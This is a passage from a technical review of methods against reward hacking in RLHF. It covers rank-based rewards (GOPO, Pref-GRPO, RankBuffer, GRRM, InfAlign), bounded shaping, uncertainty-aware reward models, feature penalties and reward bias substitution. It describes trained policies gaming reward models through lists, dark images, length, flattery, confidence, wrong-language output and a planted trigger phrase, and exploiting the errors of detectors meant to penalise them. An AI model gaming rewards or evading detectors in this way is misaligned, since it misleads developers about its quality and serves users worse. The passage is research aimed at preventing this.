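When the bonus for lists is at most one standard deviation, using ranks on GRPO's scale weakens the push towards lists by only 2% to 3%. If lists compete with many answers of similar quality, even a modest bonus places them above some better answers, and ranks preserve these errors in the order. GOPO's larger advantages more than cancel the benefit of using ranks, so GOPO pushes towards lists more strongly than GRPO until the bonus reaches about three standard deviations.

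Ranks help more when the bonus is huge. At ten standard deviations, they weaken the push by 29% and preserve much more of the information about quality. One extra standard deviation of true quality raises an answer's advantage by 0.24 on average under GRPO and by 0.66 under ranks on the same scale. The same effect appeared in the small-group example, where GRPO discouraged the second-best answer and GOPO encouraged it. A ranking method is therefore most useful against rare, extreme scores, and much less useful against the moderate preferences for length or agreement that researchers usually find in reward models.

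### Win rates in image generation

The cleanest published test of ranks comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly available text-to-image model. GRPO works much as it does for text. The model generates eight images for a prompt, and a reward model scores each one.

With two common reward models, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. Training on HPSv2 produced oversaturated colours and a collapse in quality at around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark. Combining HPSv2 with a second reward for how well the image matched the text reduced the damage but did not remove it.

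Wang and colleagues replaced each image's score with its win rate within the group,

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\big[\,i \text{ preferred to } j\,\big],$$

and then standardised the win rates as GRPO standardises scores. If the comparisons form a consistent order without ties, the win rates are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so the advantages are ranks on GRPO's scale. Larger steps of GOPO's kind therefore cannot explain any improvement.

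Their full method also used a different reward model, which compares two images and picks the better one. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained another version that used UnifiedReward's ordinary scores only to decide which image won each comparison. The table shows results on two tests of whether images match their prompts, along with UnifiedReward's own score.

| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score |
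|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 |

Changing scores to win rates added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, and the pairwise model added another 5.14. Using order alone therefore produced only about an eighth of the total gain on UniGenBench and a quarter of the gain on GenEval. The rest came from the pairwise model, which judged the images better. The differences between the two versions that used UnifiedReward are small and have no error bars.

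However, the drift towards darkness in the sample images was much weaker with win rates than with scores, although the reward model was the same. UnifiedReward's score even ended slightly higher with win rates, so the improvement was not a side effect of optimising less. The images are direct evidence that ranks can reduce a particular bias, but Wang and colleagues did not count dark images or measure average brightness, which would have shown the size of the reduction.

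Their explanation is what they call an *illusory advantage*. Reward models give similar images nearly identical scores, and GRPO's standardisation turns the tiny gaps into large advantages. But win rates also magnify tiny gaps, because the best of eight nearly identical images still gets a win rate of 1 and the worst gets 0.

The uneven spacing of the scores is a more likely explanation. When one image in a group of eight scores far above the others, its GRPO advantage can reach 2.65. With win rates, the top image's advantage never exceeds 1.53. If unusually dark images sometimes scored far above the rest, win rates would have limited their influence. Capping GRPO's advantages at 1.53 would test this explanation.

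When Wang and colleagues randomly flipped each outcome of the pairwise model with probability 0.1, the UniGenBench score fell only slightly, from 69.46 to 67.92. On average, such flips change a win rate $w$ to $0.9w + 0.1(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8w$, which preserves the order, and standardisation then restores the scale. A consistent preference for dark images would change the order, so this test does not measure resistance to bias.

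Pairwise comparison also takes longer. With eight images per prompt, computing the rewards for a training step took 7 seconds instead of 3, and with sixteen it took 22 instead of 5. A developer who already has ordinary scores can convert them to win rates with almost no extra computation.

### Comparing answers instead of grading them

In text generation, too, ranking methods often change the source of the order along with the form of the reward. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a method for open-ended questions in which a language model judges the answers. For each prompt it stores a few earlier answers, sorted from worst to best. The judge places each new answer between two of these stored answers, then ranks any new answers that landed in the same gap. With $q_i$ for an answer's final position, from 0 for the worst to $G-1$ for the best, the reward is

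$$r_i = -1 + \frac{2\,q_i}{G-1},$$

plus a small bonus for correct formatting. GRPO then standardises these rewards, so the updates are about as large as usual. As the policy improves, new answers join the stored ones, mostly near the top of the list, and unused ones drop out.

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on 1,000 prompts. Across four benchmarks, RankBuffer averaged 57.3, compared with 53.1 for GRPO and 53.4 for the best other method that graded answers separately. The same judge model provided the training rewards and scored all four benchmarks, so any feature it overrates would raise the benchmark scores as well.

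Variants of the method suggest that the quality of the order mattered more than the use of ranks. When the judge gave all the answers within each gap the same average rank, the overall result fell to 54.3, close to GRPO's. In another variant, the judge saw only labels for the stored answers, not their text. The rewards were still ranks, but the order was much less reliable. This variant scored 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2, one of the four benchmarks, compared with 82.8 for the full method and 72.7 for GRPO.

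RankBuffer performed about as well as the strongest competing ranking method while needing less than half as much text from the judge. Its experiments don't measure any specific bias, but the paper's ethics statement warns that policies trained this way may inherit systematic biases from the judge.

GRRM, a translation model by Yang and colleagues, reads all the candidate translations of a passage together, compares them in writing, ranks them and assigns scores that follow the ranking. GRPO uses the spacing of those scores as well as their order, so this is a test of comparative judging rather than of ranks alone.

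Yang and colleagues trained translation policies on several reward signals. Policies trained on two of these, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a generative model that graded translations one at a time, tended to answer in English when the task called for another language. The effect shows in the scores out of 100 that a language model gave to translations from English into seven other languages. The policy scored 65.7 before reinforcement learning, 64.9 with the Bradley-Terry rewards, 8.2 with the one-at-a-time grades and 83.9 with GRRM.

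GRRM evidently prevented the failure, although Yang and colleagues report quality ratings rather than the share of answers in the wrong language. BLEURT, an automatic measure that scores each translation separately against a human reference instead of comparing translations with each other, evidently prevented it too, with a rating of 82.0. The reference was in the right language, which apparently gave BLEURT the information that the two failing reward signals lacked. Converting those signals' scores into ranks would still have put any English answer that they scored highest in first place.

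Yang and colleagues warn that ranking can also give a high relative score to the best of several bad translations. If every candidate in a group is in English, for example, one of them still comes first. Ordinary GRPO has the same weakness because it subtracts the group's mean. Comparing a group with RankBuffer's stored answers could show that the whole group is poor, but RankBuffer's reward keeps only the order within the group.

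### Percentiles of the reference policy

An answer's rank within a group depends on which other answers the policy happened to produce. InfAlign (Balashankar et al.) avoids this by using PPO to train the policy on a calibrated reward, which is each answer's percentile among the reference policy's answers.

They tested it on PaLM 2, a Google language model, in helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summarisation. They varied the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.09, which let them compare win rates at equal KL divergence from the reference policy and avoid the main problem with GOPO's comparison. On the two dialogue tasks, training on percentiles gave better win rates at the same KL divergence than PPO on the original scores, IPO and two methods that imitate best-of-N. On summarisation, it matched the best of these methods. They judged wins with a larger PaLM 2 reward model, which agreed with human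 preferences on about 77% of test pairs.

Percentiles and GRPO gave similar trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence. Both methods put scores from different prompts on a common scale, but only GRPO keeps the relative spacing of the scores. Much of the gain over ordinary PPO may therefore come from the common scale, and little from discarding the spacing.

A rank-based method still needs a rule for how far apart to place the ranks. GOPO spaces them evenly. Balashankar and colleagues choose the spacing to suit how developers will use the model. For a model whose users will see the best of four answers, they replace the percentile $u$ with $e^{10u}$, which makes the step from 0.9 to 1 about 8,100 times as large as the step from 0 to 0.1. For resistance to repeated jailbreak attempts, where the worst answer matters most, they use $-e^{-10u}$, which puts the largest steps at the lowest percentiles.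 These choices improved win rates over the best competing method by up to 8 percentage points when the evaluation also picked the best or worst of several answers. But stretching the top of the scale puts more weight on the reward model's highest-ranked answers, where ranking errors do the most harm under strong optimisation.

Balashankar and colleagues also ran the most direct test of a spurious feature. They added "Sure" to the start of the preferred answers in the helpfulness training data, and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the start of the preferred answers in the harmlessness data. In the test data, they added the same phrases to the rejected answers, so a reward model that had learned to rely on the phrases would get these pairs wrong. The calibrated reward models remained more accurate than the uncalibrated ones, and the researchers concluded that calibration reduces reward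 hacking.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the theory of calibration. Calibration provably never gives a higher-scoring answer a lower percentile than another answer to the same prompt, so replacing scores with percentiles cannot turn a wrong ranking into a right one. Estimated percentiles can tie where the scores differ, and the treatment of ties could affect the measured accuracy. If ties don't explain the result, the two sets of reward models must have differed in some other way. The test also measured how reward models rank fixed answers, not what a policy learns from those models. A direct test would train one policy on the scores of a reward model with the planted bias and another on percentiles of the same scores, then count how often each policy begins its answers with "Sure" at the same KL divergence.

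## Correcting the score instead of discarding it

A ranking method keeps the reward model's ordering of responses, including its mistakes. Developers can instead keep the numerical score and correct it. They can limit how much a very high score counts, train a reward model that represents its own uncertainty, or subtract points for behaviour they know the score overrates. Limiting high scores corrects only errors in the size of the scores, but a better reward model or an accurate penalty can also correct the order.

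### Bounded shaping

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare each new answer's score with those of $M$ reference answers to the same prompt. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), trains the policy on

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y^{\text{ref}}_m)\big).$$

Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers the new answer to that reference answer. A lead of 3 points gives 0.95 and a lead of 6 points gives 0.998, so the policy gains little by raising an already high score.

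With many reference answers, PAR is a smoothed version of the percentile reward in which a tiny lead over a reference answer counts less than a large one. The table uses the earlier example of a reference policy that agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and shows how often the ideal policy agrees at β = 0.1.

| Lead of agreement over correction | Original scores | PAR | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
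| 0.01 points | 22% | 20% | 97% |
| 1 point | 99.98% | 72% | 97% |
| 10 points | 100% | 97% | 97% |

PAR avoids the worst result of both alternatives, but agreement still rises in every row. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so it never changes which answer scores higher. It also compresses the scores. Its slope is at most 1/4 for small gaps, so the same β restrains the policy about four times as strongly.

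Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
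| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

(The final checkpoint can score higher here than the best one because the researchers chose the best one on other prompts.) PAR prevented the collapse but did not produce a better policy than ordinary PPO stopped at the right time. Its advantage is that developers have longer to stop training. Of the three repairs in the table, only PAR kept its win rate over two epochs. It needed only one reference answer per prompt.

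Much of this benefit may be specific to PPO. Fu and colleagues found no reward hacking with GRPO in their setting, and adding PAR helped only slightly, late in training. They suspect that very large rewards destabilise PPO's value network, which GRPO lacks. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved PPO's win rate. Since PAR strengthens the KL penalty, a comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much the shape of the curve adds.

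### Reward models that express uncertainty

Bounding a score doesn't show whether it reflects a confident judgement or a guess. The older way to distinguish them is to use an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. Suppose three models score one answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 0, 1 and 5. Both answers average 2.0, but a cautious developer would use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement, and so prefer the first answer. Duan and colleagues say ensembles make reward models more robust, but object to the resources needed to train and run several large models.

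Their alternative, the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model, builds uncertainty into one network. It calculates the score as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is how strongly the answer shows a learned feature $k$ and $\Phi_k$ is that feature's weight, the same for every answer. Neither can be negative, and the model learns a probability distribution for each instead of a single value. Training balances the fit to the comparisons against a charge for moving these distributions away from a starting assumption that favours values near zero. A feature that does little to explain people's choices therefore tends to lose its weight.

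The Bayesian model, with Gemma 2B and 40,000 comparisons, reached 72.5% on RewardBench, against 64.5% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 65.2% for an ensemble. On test pairs whose rejected answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Unlike shaping or ranking, this correction can change the order of answers.

The evidence from trained policies is less consistent. Duan and colleagues used PPO to train two 8-billion-parameter Llama models and tested them on eight benchmarks. The average of the published scores rose from 67.5% to 75.0% for one model, but only from 62.1% to 62.3% for the other. The paper's own averages imply larger gains, but its averages for the original models do not match the individual scores. Nearly all of the first model's gain came from two benchmarks, including a jump of 39 points on the trivia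 test TriviaQA. A change that large probably reflects how the model presents its answers more than what it knows. In a more direct test, two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's 51% of the time and the original's 31%.

Uncertainty estimates help only with errors where the estimated uncertainty is high. If raters consistently reward flattery, a flattery feature predicts their choices well, so nothing in the data would lead the Bayesian model to drop it. The members of an ensemble trained on those choices would also give similar scores.

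In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit. Their method scores each answer in two ways and reduces the answer's influence on training when the main score exceeds the other by an unusual amount. If an error raises both scores equally, no test based on their difference can do better than guessing at detecting it.

When an error affects only one score, the method also reduces the distortion that GRPO spreads to the other answers' advantages. Suppose one answer in a group of eight has an inflated score and the other seven tie. GRPO gives the inflated answer an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38 each. Cutting the inflated answer's advantage to a tenth afterwards doesn't change the other seven. Tian and colleagues instead reduce its weight before calculating the group's average and spread. With a reliability of 0.1, its advantage is at most 0.1, and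 the others' are within 0.014 of zero.

They applied this to medical questions, where one judge graded answers against a rubric and another graded them without it. A third judge, not used in training, gave the resulting answers an average score of 0.317, up from 0.271. The share of answers that overclaimed fell from 24.6% to 22.0%.

### Penalties on a named feature

When developers know which behaviour the score overrates, they can subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing agreement with users' mistakes. Let $A(x,y)$ equal 1 if answer $y$ endorses the mistake in prompt $x$ and 0 if it corrects the mistake. For prompts in which the user is wrong, the corrected score is $r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y)$, where $r(x,y)$ is the original score and $\lambda(x)$ is the penalty.

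The penalty multiplies the weight of every endorsing answer by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. With $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference policy's endorsing and correcting answers, agreement stays at its original rate when $m_1 e^{-\lambda/\beta} = m_0$. Solving for λ, and applying no penalty where training would already reduce agreement, gives

$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}.$$

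The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution among all policies that endorse the mistake no more often than the reference policy does.

If every endorsement scores one point above every correction, the required penalty is one point. When scores vary, the penalty is harder to guess and can depend on β. In the earlier example, 1% of endorsements score 5, the rest score 0, and every correction scores 1. No penalty is needed there at β = 1, but 1.70 points are needed at β = 1/2.

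The penalty corrects how often the policy agrees with the user but not which agreeing responses it gives. In that example at β = 1/2, it brings endorsement down from 88% to the original 20%, but 99.6% of the remaining endorsements are the ones that scored 5. If these are the most flattering, the user still sees a more flattering model than the original. The penalty also does not reduce sycophancy that was already present.

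All of this depends on detecting agreement reliably. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge, a small trained classifier or a probe on the network's internal activations. They warn that stance is often implicit and that a policy trained against a detector may exploit its errors. Suppose the reference policy endorses a mistake 20% of the time, the reward model scores endorsing it one point higher than not endorsing it, and the detector misses one endorsement in twenty. With a one-point penalty for detected endorsements, the ideal policy endorses the mistake 21% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it does so 99.6% of the time, almost always in a form that the detector misses.

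The detector also has to recognise when the user is wrong, or the penalty would discourage agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but it is unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### Penalties updated during training

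A fixed penalty covers only behaviour that someone anticipated. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) adds penalties as new undesirable behaviours appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's answers with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list, and each match lowers the answer's score by half a point. A penalty is dropped from the list if no answer in the sample triggers it.

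The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counselling conversations and on short stories. Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

| Benchmark | Training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
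|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling (MindEval) | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Unlike PAR, the penalties improved the best checkpoint as well as the last one. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the main counselling results, so those results could have been biased towards its own preferences. But with a different judge, Kimi K3, the final lead was even larger, at 4.06 to 3.54.

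Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They paired high-scoring answers that triggered no penalties with answers that triggered at least one, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons. Accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy without penalties on the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the exploits were mostly different from the original ones.

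### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when removing one bias from a score leads the policy to exploit another. They demonstrated it with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, using GRPO with a KL weight of 0.02. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran four random seeds for each value.

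| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer is stated with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

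Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, because expressing doubt takes words, and that reward models favour confident answers anyway. The experiment shows that confidence rose more clearly than it shows why accuracy fell. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may have left less room to work out a fact, which would mean the penalty overcorrected. This is more plausible because the reward model's developers had already curated its training data to remove a preference for length.

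Other features of an answer also vary with length. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had behaved badly, answers that endorsed the behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, but sycophancy did not clearly rise in the GRPO experiment.

### Why a fixed test cannot certify a repair

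A benchmark's test answers are fixed, but the policy that results from training also depends on the reference policy, which determines the features that tend to occur together. Lamparth and colleagues turn this into a proof with a simple model. Suppose a score adds up an answer's length, confidence and true quality, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a repair removes length from the sum. The average of any other feature under the ideal policy then changes by minus its covariance with length in the reference policy, divided by β. Here are four possible reference policies at β = 1:

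| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improvement with a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The original score, the repaired score and the test answers are the same in all four cases. No statistic that a benchmark could calculate from them can therefore distinguish the four outcomes, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of each test answer.

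The proof shows that a fixed test can mislead, but it does not show how often this happens. It also requires test answers that do not come from the reference policy, which is usually the case for benchmarks. If the answers did come from that policy and their true quality were known, a developer could in principle predict the result by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. At small β, however, the prediction would depend on answers too rare to appear in the sample.

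The alternative is to optimise against both the original and the repaired score, then compare the resulting answers. Best-of-N or a short training run is enough. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring true quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two reference policies from different model families. They prove that these measurements distinguish the four outcomes, but this is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by changes in quality and in the other features. In practice, true quality is hard to measure, and it is hard to decide which features to track because the policy may exploit one that nobody measured.

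A re-evaluation of published corrections shows that whether a method appears to work can depend on how it is tested. One method adjusts scores to remove their correlation with length. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average correlation across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models favoured shorter answers after the adjustment, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. As with the earlier length correlations, the within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for training.

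Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to certify a successful repair. Five showed lower true quality in some setting, two of them only in the researchers' own re-evaluation. Twelve others reported better quality after optimisation but did not track a stated set of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality after optimisation. None measured the trained policy's confidence. Many of the repairs may still have worked, but the published results cannot rule out that a new bias replaced the old one.

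### Substitution under ranking

Ranking does not single out a feature to remove, so Lamparth and colleagues' definition of a repair does not cover it. The definition does cover a length penalty that a developer subtracts before ranking the answers, and that penalty can shift the policy towards confidence just as it can with scores. With scores, removing a feature also changes their overall spread and therefore the effective strength of the KL penalty, a complication that ranks avoid.

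But ranking can shift influence from one bias to another even without a penalty. In the earlier calculation with an enormous bonus for lists, using ranks weakened the push towards lists but made the rest of the score count almost three times as much. That helps if the rest of the score measures quality, but if it includes a small bonus for sounding confident, the push towards sounding confident grows by the same factor.

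Ranking accuracy cannot show this change, so a comparison of the two methods must measure confidence, length and sycophancy in the trained policies' answers.
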